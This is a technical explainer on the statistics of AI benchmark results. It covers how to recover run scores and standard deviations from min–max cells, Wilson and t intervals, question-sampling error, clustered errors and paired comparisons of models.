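The middle score of three runs is 3 × mean − minimum − maximum. If the cell prints offsets from the mean, this equals the mean plus the lower offset minus the upper one. For GPT-4o mini on *CORE-Bench Medium*, the result is 30.37 + 5.93 − 5.19 = 31.11%, or 14 of 45 tasks. With two decimals in the cell, rounding can shift the middle score by at most 0.015 percentage points, so the number of solved tasks is certain on any benchmark with up to about 3,000 tasks, as long as each task is scored only as solved or not solved.

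With four or more runs, the cell no longer fixes every score, but it does limit the SD. Let a be the distance from the mean down to the minimum and b the distance up to the maximum. Distances from the mean always add up to zero if those below it count as negative, so the distances of the n − 2 unseen runs must add up to a − b. The SD is smallest when the unseen runs all have the same score, which gives

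smallest SD = √[(a² + b² + (a − b)²/(n − 2))/(n − 1)].

For the largest SD, let d be any run's distance from the mean. Because the run lies between the minimum and the maximum, (d + a)(b − d) can't be negative, and so d² is at most ab + (b − a)d. Adding this up over all the runs makes the last term vanish, and the sum of the squares is at most nab. This gives

SD ≤ √[nab/(n − 1)].

In a constructed example, four runs on 45 tasks solve a mean of 23, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 26. The two runs not shown by the range therefore solve 46 tasks between them. The SD is 2.4 tasks if each solves 23, and 3.5 if one solves 20 and the other 26. A reader who needs a single cautious figure can use the upper limit of 3.5.

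Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine clinical trials that report a range but no SD. In *Estimating the mean and variance from the median, range, and the size*, Hozo, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2005) proposed dividing the range by 4 for samples of 16 to 70 and by 6 for larger ones. For samples of up to 15, their formula amounts to dividing by √12, or 3.46, when the data are symmetric. Wan and colleagues considered these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and proposed dividing by the expected range for the exact sample size, as in the last column of the table above. *Ten circumstances and solutions for finding the sample mean and standard deviation*, a later review, also describes methods that depend on the sample size.

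The small-sample formula of Hozo and colleagues doesn't work for benchmark cells. Three evenly spaced scores have an SD of half their range, but the formula gives 29%. No set of fewer than seven scores can have an SD as small as 29% of its range. Hozo and colleagues tested the formula on samples of eight or more, so they did not encounter this problem.

For three runs, Wan and colleagues' method gives an SD of 59% of the range, although the SD of three scores can't exceed 58%. The figure is higher because the method estimates the true SD, and the SD of a small sample tends to fall short of that. In the University of York table, the average shortfall for three observations is 11%. With three runs it is better to recover the middle score and calculate the SD directly, though the result is probably a little low.

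The method works well on real data when there are more runs. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports individual results for six seeds on five measures, each out of 200 problems. The seed determined which problems were tested, so the spread includes the effect of that choice. Dividing each range by 2.53 gives an estimate within 5% of the actual sample SD on four measures. On the fifth, the estimate is 2.6 points and the actual SD is 2.3, because one seed solved only 40 problems while the other five solved between 48 and 53, which stretched the range more than the SD.

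Even when the SD of the reported runs is known exactly, it is only an estimate of the long-run SD. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run SD runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times a three-run estimate. GPT-4o mini's estimate is 5.6 points, so its interval is 2.9 to 35 points. With six runs, the interval would be 0.62 to 2.5 times the estimate.

Ginjala and colleagues used an SD from six training seeds to calculate how many seeds a comparison of speech models would need. They warned that the answers were accurate only to an order of magnitude, and told readers to take one of them, 94 seeds, as "more than anyone will train". The warning is fair, because the number of seeds needed is proportional to the square of the SD, and the upper end of the interval for that square is about 15 times the lower end.

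### A 95% interval from a few runs

For GPT-4o mini, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run mean (run mean ± t × SD/√n) is 16.5% to 44.3%. The printed range, 24.4% to 35.6%, is only 40% as wide.

A reader can estimate the interval's width from the range alone. The next table does this by combining the limits on the SD with the t multiplier. For three or more runs, it gives a lowest and highest possible width, because the SD also depends on where the unprinted scores lie.

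| Runs | t multiplier | SD as a multiple of the range | Width of the 95% interval as a multiple of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.71 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.50–0.58 | 2.5–2.9 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.41–0.58 | 1.3–1.8 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.9–1.4 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.24–0.53 | 0.34–0.75 |

For three runs, the rule of thumb for approximating a confidence interval is to make the range two and a half to three times as wide and centre it on the mean. At about five runs, the range and the confidence interval have similar widths, which agrees with the 93.8% that the coverage formula gives for five runs. At ten runs, the range is wider than the interval, so a reader who treats it as a confidence interval will think the mean is less certain than it is.

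Unlike the coverage formula for the median, the t interval assumes normally distributed scores, as Gosset (1908) did in working out the mathematics behind it. Averaging over many tasks brings benchmark scores closer to a normal distribution, but crashes and other events that affect a whole run move them further from one. With the crashing server, three runs that all score 70% give a t interval of zero width, which is no better than the range.

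Authors sometimes replace t with 1.96, the multiplier for a known SD. With three runs, an interval labelled 95% then has only 81% coverage. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) reports 95% intervals from eight runs and uses the t multiplier, 2.36, because eight is a small number of runs. Its intervals are about 21% wider than they would be with 1.96.

The bootstrap, another common method, does not assume a normal distribution. In its simplest form, it draws many new samples from the reported runs, allowing repeats, and uses the middle 95% of their means as the interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training agents by trial and error, notes that scores in that field are often skewed, with extreme values more frequent than in a normal distribution. It says bootstrap intervals are often more robust, especially for results combined across tasks.

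For three runs of a single score, however, the simple bootstrap is useless, because its 95% interval is just the min–max range. If the three scores are different, a new sample consists of the lowest score three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. The method cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so the interval starts at the minimum and, by the same reasoning, ends at the maximum. That range contains the long-run mean at most 75% of the time.

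No method can correct for a few runs that happen to have similar scores. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds in each of eight simulated environments. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments the interval from 20 seeds was wider than the one from three, because the first three scores happened to be close together and the next 17 widened the spread. If scores were normally distributed, this should happen about one time in thirty, so two cases in eight may be a sign that the scores included the kind of extreme values that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

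### A check on eight published runs

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues print the scores from eight runs of one version of their puzzle-solving system, so these formulas can be tried on real data. Every run used the same starting programs and the same random seed for the search, and only the language model's answers during the search varied. The scores, out of 120 puzzles with partial credit for some, were 67.8, 66.3, 66.8, 63.8, 67.8, 68.3, 66.8 and 63.3. The mean is 66.4 and the SD is 1.86. The 95% t interval is 64.8 to 67.9, about 3.1 puzzles wide, while the range is 5.0 puzzles wide.

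The range grows with the number of runs as the theory predicts. Across the eight runs, the average range is 2.1 puzzles for all possible pairs, 3.2 for all sets of three and 4.3 for all sets of five. Multiplying the normal constants by 1.86 gives predicted ranges of 2.1, 3.1 and 4.3. For all eight runs the predicted range is 5.3, slightly more than the actual range.

There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight runs, and each set stands for a table cell that the researchers might have published if they had stopped at three. Three of the eight scores are below the eight-run mean and five are above it, so one set lies entirely below the mean and ten lie entirely above it. That makes 11 of the 56 ranges, or 20%, that miss the mean. The formula's 25% is the chance of missing the unknown long-run mean. The expected share is lower for the eight-run mean, about 18% or ten sets if scores are normal,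 because the three runs in each set also count towards that mean. The observed 20% is close to this, but the sets share so many runs that they are far from 56 independent tests.

Narrow ranges miss the mean most often. In 16 of the sets the range is at most 1.5 puzzles wide, and ten of those ranges miss the mean, compared with one of the other 40. This is expected when scores are normally distributed, because the run mean is then no closer to the long-run mean when the range happens to be narrow. The 75% for three runs is an average over wide and narrow ranges, so it is too high for a cell whose range is unusually narrow for its benchmark.

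The t interval does better, containing the eight-run mean in 55 of the 56 sets. The exception is the set 67.8, 67.8 and 68.3, whose interval is 67.3 to 68.7. A table would show this set as 67.97 (−0.17/+0.33), which looks very precise but is 1.6 puzzles above the eight-run mean. The set 66.3, 66.8 and 66.8 has an equally narrow range and would appear as 66.63 (−0.33/+0.17), which is within 0.3 of the eight-run mean. A reader who saw only one of these cells could not tell whether its mean was close to the eight-run mean.

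## Adding the uncertainty from the choice of questions

Every run behind HAL's GPT-4o cell used the same 45 tasks, so no number of runs could show how much the long-run mean would differ on 45 different tasks. *Question-sampling error* is the uncertainty from testing on these questions rather than others of the same kind.

This error can be large even if a model always gives the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If its answers never change, its min–max range has zero width. But suppose the benchmark's makers drew the questions at random from a large pool, and the model gets half of that pool right. Its score would then vary between sets of 100 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 questions.

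Whether this error matters depends on what the reader uses the score to measure. On the *fixed-benchmark reading*, the score measures performance on these exact questions, and only variation between runs makes it uncertain. On the *wider-population reading*, it is evidence about performance on the larger set of questions the benchmark represents, so question-sampling error counts too.

### A second interval for the GPT-4o cell

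HAL's three runs solved 24, 25 and 26 tasks, so the min–max range is 4.4 points wide. For the wider-population reading, a better guide is the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that dates from 1927. If a model would solve a share θ of all tasks of this kind, its score on N randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/N). The 95% Wilson interval consists of every θ that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed score p. Solving for θ gives

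[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

For a score of 25 out of 45 tasks, the interval is 41.2% to 69.1%, about 28 points wide and more than six times the width of the printed range. The calculation treats the cell as a single run with that score, but including the other two runs would narrow the interval only slightly.

### Which part repetition removes

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score averaged over R runs on N questions as

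variance = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N.

As before, pᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i in one run. σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ between questions, which is V in the formula for the run SD, and μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a question. Running a question again gives another result with the same pᵢ, so R runs divide the μ_w term by R but don't change the σ_b² term. Adding questions reduces both terms. On the fixed-benchmark reading, a repetition of the experiment would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty add no uncertainty and the variance is μ_w/(NR).

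The constructed agent from earlier always solves 20 of 45 tasks, never solves 15, and has an even chance on the other 10. Its μ_w is (10 × 0.25)/45, or 0.056. Its σ_b² is the average of the pᵢ² minus the square of the average pᵢ, which is 0.500 − 0.309, or 0.191. If the wider population has the same mix of tasks, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Runs | Standard error for these tasks (points) | Standard error for the wider population (points) |
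|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 45 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 45 | unlimited | 0 | 6.5 |
| 180 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

One run on 180 tasks takes as many attempts as four runs on 45 tasks. It estimates the mean score over the wider population of tasks with a smaller standard error than any number of runs on the 45 tasks could.

The two parts add up to p(1 − p), where p is the long-run mean, so the standard error of a single run for the wider population is √(p(1 − p)/N), the same expression as the upper limit on the run SD given earlier. For GPT-4o it is 7.4 points. If the tasks are independent, N times the square of the run SD estimates μ_w, here 0.022. The standard error is then 7.2 points for the mean of three runs and would be 7.1 with unlimited runs. HAL's second and third runs, at an average of $54 each, reduced the standard error by about 0.2 points. Three runs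 give a poor estimate of μ_w, but even if the true run SD were twice the estimate, the standard error for three runs would still be 6.5 points.

Unlimited repetition divides the variance of a single run by 1 + μ_w/σ_b², so the benefit depends on how the pᵢ are spread. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a hypothetical benchmark with the pᵢ spread evenly from 0 to 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and μ_w is 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. The benefit may be much smaller on a real benchmark.

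### A measurement on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website with an official judge that tests submitted solutions. They ran 16 models five times on every problem with each of two prompts. One problem had missing responses, so they dropped it for all models, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 judged answers. The main results come from the more detailed prompt. The medians below exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent with the others.

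Five runs on 99 problems give 495 results, and it is tempting to calculate a confidence interval as if all 495 were independent. Zhou and colleagues show that this pooled interval is wrong on both readings. For new problems it was too narrow by a median factor of 2.05, because five answers to one problem contain much less information than answers to five problems. For the fixed set it was too wide by a median factor of 1.96, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as chance. Three of the models illustrate the arithmetic:

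| Model | Score | 95% interval width, same 99 problems (points) | Width if all results are pooled (points) | Width, new problems (points) | Most that repetition could narrow the new-problem interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 23% |

For new problems, pooling R runs makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about √(1 + (R − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the single-run variance that comes from differences between problems, σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w). With five runs and the median ρ of 0.744, this factor is 1.99, close to the measured 2.05.

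Zhou and colleagues also simulated benchmarks modelled on three of their systems. The pooled 95% intervals contained the mean for the wider population of problems in only 60% to 72% of the simulated datasets. Intervals designed for the fixed problems contained it in 12% to 48%, so a reader who applies them to the wider population can be badly misled.

The last column of the table compares unlimited runs with a single run. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The reduction is limited because, on average, a model had the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems changed nothing. The variance would fall by a quarter for the median model, compared with two thirds in Miller's hypothetical example.

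When the researchers ranked the 16 models and compared neighbours on the same problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs were unresolved at the 95% level. The unresolved gaps were as large as 5.5 points, and the three resolved gaps ranged from 6.9 to 8.3 points. These comparisons redrew the problems at random, so they apply to the wider population of problems. If the benchmark is treated as fixed, the paper's estimates of μ_w separate nine of the 15 pairs, one of them only barely.

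The variance formula also gives the best number of runs for a team that is building a benchmark. If a new problem costs c_p and each generated answer costs c_g, a budget B pays for B/(c_p + R·c_g) problems. Substituting this for N and minimising the variance gives

R* = √(μ_w·c_p/(σ_b²·c_g)).

If problems are free, a single run on as many as possible is best. With the paper's median figures, five runs are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. R* passes 1 at a cost ratio of about 3.5, but the number of runs must be whole, so a second run is worthwhile only above a ratio of about 7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate μ_w and σ_b² separately, which a single run can't do.

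These figures come from one benchmark of short Python problems at temperature 0.3. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would probably raise μ_w. Some of the measured μ_w may come from the judge, because the same program can finish within the time limit once and exceed it the next time.

Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified suggest how far the figures might apply elsewhere. DeepSWE-preview had a run SD of 1.0 points at temperature 1.0, against a single-run standard error of 2.1 points for new tasks. Unlimited repetition would narrow that interval by about 12%, close to the median in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But Qwen3-32B had a run SD of 1.8 points against a standard error of 1.9. Taken at face value, those figures mean that repetition would narrow its interval more than it would for any model in the LeetCode experiment.

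### Questions that come in groups

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. To estimate the standard error, an analyst averages the runs for each question, takes the standard deviation of those averages across questions and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. The analyst doesn't need to add a separate term for run-to-run variation, because the spread of the averages already includes it.

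The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. The reading test DROP, for example, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore uses a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same passage, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. If both scores tend to be on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case where a model always gets either every question about a passage right or every one wrong, each passage counts as a single observation.

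For Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions about 588 passages gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only about a tenth. Treating pooled answers from several runs as independent is the same mistake as ignoring passages, since a question that a model answers five times is a cluster of five answers.

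Dependence between questions may be common. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of it in the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A reader who sees only a mean and range can't correct for this dependence. Knowing the number of groups helps, and Miller suggests that authors print it beside the number of questions.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

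Miller's intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using it on the smaller, specialised benchmarks that are now common.

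The problem is easiest to see near 0% and 100%. *CORE-Bench Medium* has a second GPT-4o mini entry, in which the agent solved none of the 45 tasks in its only run. The normal-approximation interval is 0% to 0%, which would mean that the agent could never solve such a task. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7.9%.

To measure how often intervals miss the true accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals from redrawn questions also had coverage below 95%.

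Averaging coverage over all accuracies understates how poorly the normal approximation works for very good or very bad models. For example, if a model has a true accuracy of 95% and the benchmark has 20 questions, the model gets all 20 right 36% of the time. The normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true accuracy. Overall, its intervals contain the true accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson intervals, which is still below the nominal 95%.

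Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts with every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After S correct answers to N questions, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. If a model solves none of 45 tasks, the interval runs from 0.1% to 7.7%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

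In the simulations with grouped questions (clusters), Miller's clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. However, Bayesian intervals depend on their starting assumption, and in some tests where the true accuracies were less evenly spread, they were too wide for small benchmarks. The paper does not name a number of questions above which the normal approximation becomes safe.

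For a middling score, the normal approximation and the Wilson interval give similar results. For GPT-4o, the first gives 41.0% to 70.1% and the second 41.2% to 69.1%. Entering all 135 results from the three runs into the Wilson formula would give 47% to 64%, a much larger error than choosing one method over the other. A reader without results for each task should use the number of tasks as N, even if the table cell averages several runs. The interval will be somewhat too wide, but not by much if most tasks have the same result in every run.

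### The dispute over what a score is for

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two readings "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same is true of the LeetCode results, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's lead of 5.5 points over Qwen-Plus is 3.5 standard errors on the fixed-benchmark reading, but the results don't show which model would do better on new problems.

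The main argument for the wider-population reading is that people use benchmarks to learn about something beyond the questions themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* says of a benchmark's questions that "we almost never care about those particular items". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments, says in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that evaluations are often used to assess claims about capabilities in real-world settings. Wang allows only a few exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions, or a set of important open problems where the goal is to solve those exact problems.

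Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives other uses for the fixed-benchmark reading, including reporting performance on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed bank of questions and comparing two models on the same problems. Anyone repeating such an evaluation would use the same problems, so on this view their differences in difficulty are not sampling noise. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether an update changed a model's score on the company's test suite does not need an interval that allows for other test suites.

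Ye and Wang disagree most clearly about comparisons between models. Ye applies the fixed reading to two models on one benchmark, while Wang would include question-sampling error in most such comparisons. The wording of the claim can settle which interval to use. The fixed-benchmark interval is enough for "Model B scores higher than model A on these 99 problems", but "Model B is better at programming" needs at least the wider one, and readers usually take a leaderboard to mean the latter. The wider interval need not be too wide to be useful, because much of the question-sampling error cancels when both models answer the same questions.

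A min–max range applies only when the benchmark's questions are treated as fixed. A paper that reports only this range and then discusses a model's general ability omits the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is often the larger part.

### Questions that nobody drew at random

The formulas for the wider population assume that the questions are a random sample, which is seldom true of benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took every eligible LeetCode problem from one period, so they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a sample from a wider population. They report results both for those problems alone and for the wider population.

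Sometimes the questions do come from a real population. HAL tests agents on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the 50 were a random subset, we could use them to calculate an interval for the score on all 500. The standard error would be about 5% smaller than the usual formula gives, because the agent has already attempted a tenth of the population.

More often the population is hypothetical. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats tasks as draws from the process each benchmark's makers use to construct and grade them. An interval then describes the scores to expect if the same makers built more benchmarks the same way. The paper warns that doing well on new tasks like those in the benchmark does not establish that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

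When questions are selected deliberately, the standard formula can overstate the standard error. For example, a hypothetical benchmark always has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a model would solve 90% of all such easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The standard formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Because every version has the same mix of easy and hard questions, the correct figure is √((0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8)/100), or 3.5 points.

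The way questions are selected can also bias the score. If a benchmark's makers discard every question that an older model solved, similar models will score lower than they would on the full range of such questions. Adding more questions chosen in the same way would only narrow the interval around a score that is too low. In a related distinction, the International Network's guidance links the number of questions to statistical power and their diversity to support for broader inferences.

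Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test. A confidence interval can show how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind, but it can't supply that theory. Anyone claiming the capability still has to argue that this kind of question measures it.

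More questions also do not reduce the effect of the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including nine from HAL, using a reliability score from 0 to 1 for how well a benchmark ranks models. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliabilities for models by at most about 0.10. *CORE-Bench Medium* has a small example of the scaffold's effect. It lists the same version of GPT-4o under a second agent with a score of 35.56%, below the 41% lower bound of the first entry's Wilson interval.

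## Comparing two models that differ by a small margin

On *CORE-Bench Medium*, HAL's three runs of GPT-4o and the benchmark makers' three runs of the same model had means 2.2 points apart. Many readers who saw this gap between two different models in a table would call them equal if their min–max ranges overlapped and different if they didn't. That rule gives the right answer here, because the ranges overlap and the model is the same, but it is often wrong with so few runs.

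### How often the ranges of equal models separate

Suppose two models have the same distribution of run scores, and each has n runs. Rank all 2n scores from lowest to highest. Because the models are equal, every way of dividing the ranks between them is equally likely. There are C(2n, n) ways, the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. The ranges are disjoint (completely separate) only if one model has all n of the highest scores, and that could be either model. So

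chance that two equal models have disjoint ranges = 2/C(2n, n).

If two models' scores come from the same distribution and the runs are independent, the chance that their min–max ranges don't overlap is 33% with two runs each, 10% with three, 2.9% with four and 0.8% with five. Ties make these chances slightly lower if ranges that touch count as overlapping. With n runs of one model and m of the other, the chance is 2/C(n + m, n). For three runs against one, this gives 50%, which is also the chance that a model's fourth run falls outside the range of its first three.

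The chance that two models' min–max ranges don't overlap rises only slowly with the true gap between the models. With three normally distributed runs each, the better model's worst run beats the other's best 26% of the time if the true gap is one run standard deviation (SD), 62% if it is two and 89% if it is three. If the models are equal, a given one's range lies entirely above the other's 5% of the time. That result is only about five times as likely when the given model is better by one SD as when the models are equal, so it is weak evidence of a real difference, especially in a table with many pairs of models to compare.

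Overlapping ranges are also weak evidence that two models perform equally well. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, if one model were truly 1.5 points better than another, their min–max ranges from three runs each would still overlap about three times in four.

When two models really do differ by a small margin, adding runs makes their min–max ranges less likely to separate, because extra runs widen both ranges. If the true gap is one standard deviation of the run scores, the ranges separate 26% of the time with three runs per model but only 7% with five. A sensible test should get better at detecting a real difference as data accumulate.

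### The worst run of one model and the best of another

Some papers also report the worst score of their own method minus the best score of a rival. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a model that writes text by filling in blanked-out tokens. They trained three models with each method and had each try to repair 3,213 programs, each with one wrong token. After one round of repairs, the new method's models scored 18.3% to 19.4%, and the standard method's models all scored 13.9%. The new method's worst model therefore beat the standard method's best by 4.4 percentage points.

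Zhang and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores, and got a p-value of 0.10. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues point out that 0.10 is the lowest p-value this test can give with three runs per group (2/C(6, 3), as derived above).

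The size of the gap, 12.4 times the SD between training seeds, is better evidence. A t test, which takes the size into account but assumes roughly normal scores, gives a p-value of 0.004. The Mann–Whitney test would still have given 0.10 if the higher-scoring model's worst run had only just beaten the other model's best run, but the t test would then have given much weaker support.

The gap between the better model's lowest score and the other model's highest also depends on the number of runs. If both models have the same standard deviation (SD) across runs, this gap averages the true difference minus the expected range of one model's scores, which is 1.69 SDs for three runs and 3.08 for ten. Researchers who train more seeds therefore tend to report a smaller gap for the same model, but a positive gap is then much stronger evidence of a real difference. With ten runs each, two equal models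 have ranges that do not overlap in only about one of 92,000 comparisons.

In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained a standard model and a version with a simplified input layer, using three seeds for each. Their mean perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) were 2.44 and 2.36, a difference of 3.3%, and the seed ranges were 4.8% and 4.6% of the means. Bochkov notes that the ranges are similar in size to the difference, but warns that comparing them doesn't test for significance or equivalence. A rough significance test is still possible because the range of three scores limits how large or small their standard deviation can be. Allowing for rounding, the difference is between 1.3 and 2 standard errors, and it would have to be at least 2.78 to be significant.

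### Overlap means something else for confidence intervals

Readers may have learned the overlap rule from confidence intervals, where it errs in the opposite direction. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the rule with the standard test for two independent estimates. When the intervals don't overlap, the difference is always significant under the standard test too, but it can also be significant when they do overlap, so the rule misses real differences more often.

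Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the means is significant, because errors in two independent estimates partly offset each other. If both estimates have standard error s, the intervals overlap until the means are 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. As a rule of thumb, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) equates two 95% intervals that just touch with a p-value of about 0.01, and an overlap of about half an arm (the distance from the mean to one end of the interval) with a p-value of about 0.05.

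If two models each have three evenly spaced scores and their min–max ranges just touch, a t test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Touching bars are therefore much weaker evidence of a difference between the models when they show three-run ranges than when they show confidence intervals, for which touching is fairly strong evidence.

Researchers often misjudge from error bars whether two means differ significantly. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues invited researchers who had published journal articles to move two means with error bars until the difference looked just significant, at a p-value of 0.05, and received 473 responses. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), respondents placed confidence intervals too far apart, at a p-value of 0.009, and standard-error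 bars too close together, at 0.109. Many also ignored whether the means came from independent groups or from repeated measurements of the same subjects. Scores from two models that answer the same questions are like repeated measurements.

*XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write software tests, still uses the overlap rule. It treats a model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their confidence intervals don't overlap, though it also runs paired tests. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports substantially overlapping intervals for six models. Because all six judged the same 30 cases, the researchers could also compare them case by case. Some pairs with overlapping intervals differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons.

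### Two models on 198 questions

In a constructed example, models A and B each make three runs on a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. A gets 138, 141 and 144 right, and B gets 142, 145 and 148. A table would show 71.2% (−1.5/+1.5) for A and 73.2% (−1.5/+1.5) for B, a gap of 2.0 points. The ranges overlap, but B scores higher in eight of the nine pairings of an A run with a B run.

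Each model has a run SD of 3 questions, or 1.5 points. The two run means are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is

√(1.52²/3 + 1.52²/3) = 1.24 points.

The t multiplier here is 2.78, compared with 4.30 for a single model's three runs, because the spread is now estimated from six runs. The 95% confidence interval is 2.0 ± 3.4 points, or about −1.4 to +5.5. With unlimited runs on these exact questions, B's average could be well above A's or slightly below it.

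This interval suits only the fixed-benchmark reading, because it leaves out question-sampling error.

### Comparing the models question by question

A paired comparison can include that error without overstating it. The analyst averages each model's results on each question, then subtracts A's average from B's. If A solved a question in two of its three runs and B solved it in all three, the difference is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The mean of these differences over all the questions is the gap between the models, 2.0 points as before. The standard error of the gap is the SD of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

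Published tables don't give the SD of the differences, so assume it is 0.35. The standard error is then 0.35/√198, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is about −2.9 to +6.9. For comparison, here is the interval an analyst would get by treating A's and B's questions as two separate random samples:

| Method | Variation included | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run scores only | Runs | 1.2 | −1.4 to +5.5 |
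| Paired, question by question | Runs and questions | 2.5 | −2.9 to +6.9 |
| Unpaired | Runs and questions | 4.1 | −6.1 to +10.1 |

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang explains this with exams. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If they take the same exam, that explanation disappears. In a formula given by Miller, with r as the correlation between the two models' scores across questions,

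SE(gap)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B.

When r is 0, pairing makes no difference. If the models have equal standard errors and r is 0.5, the gap has the same standard error as a single model's score. In the constructed example, r is 0.64.

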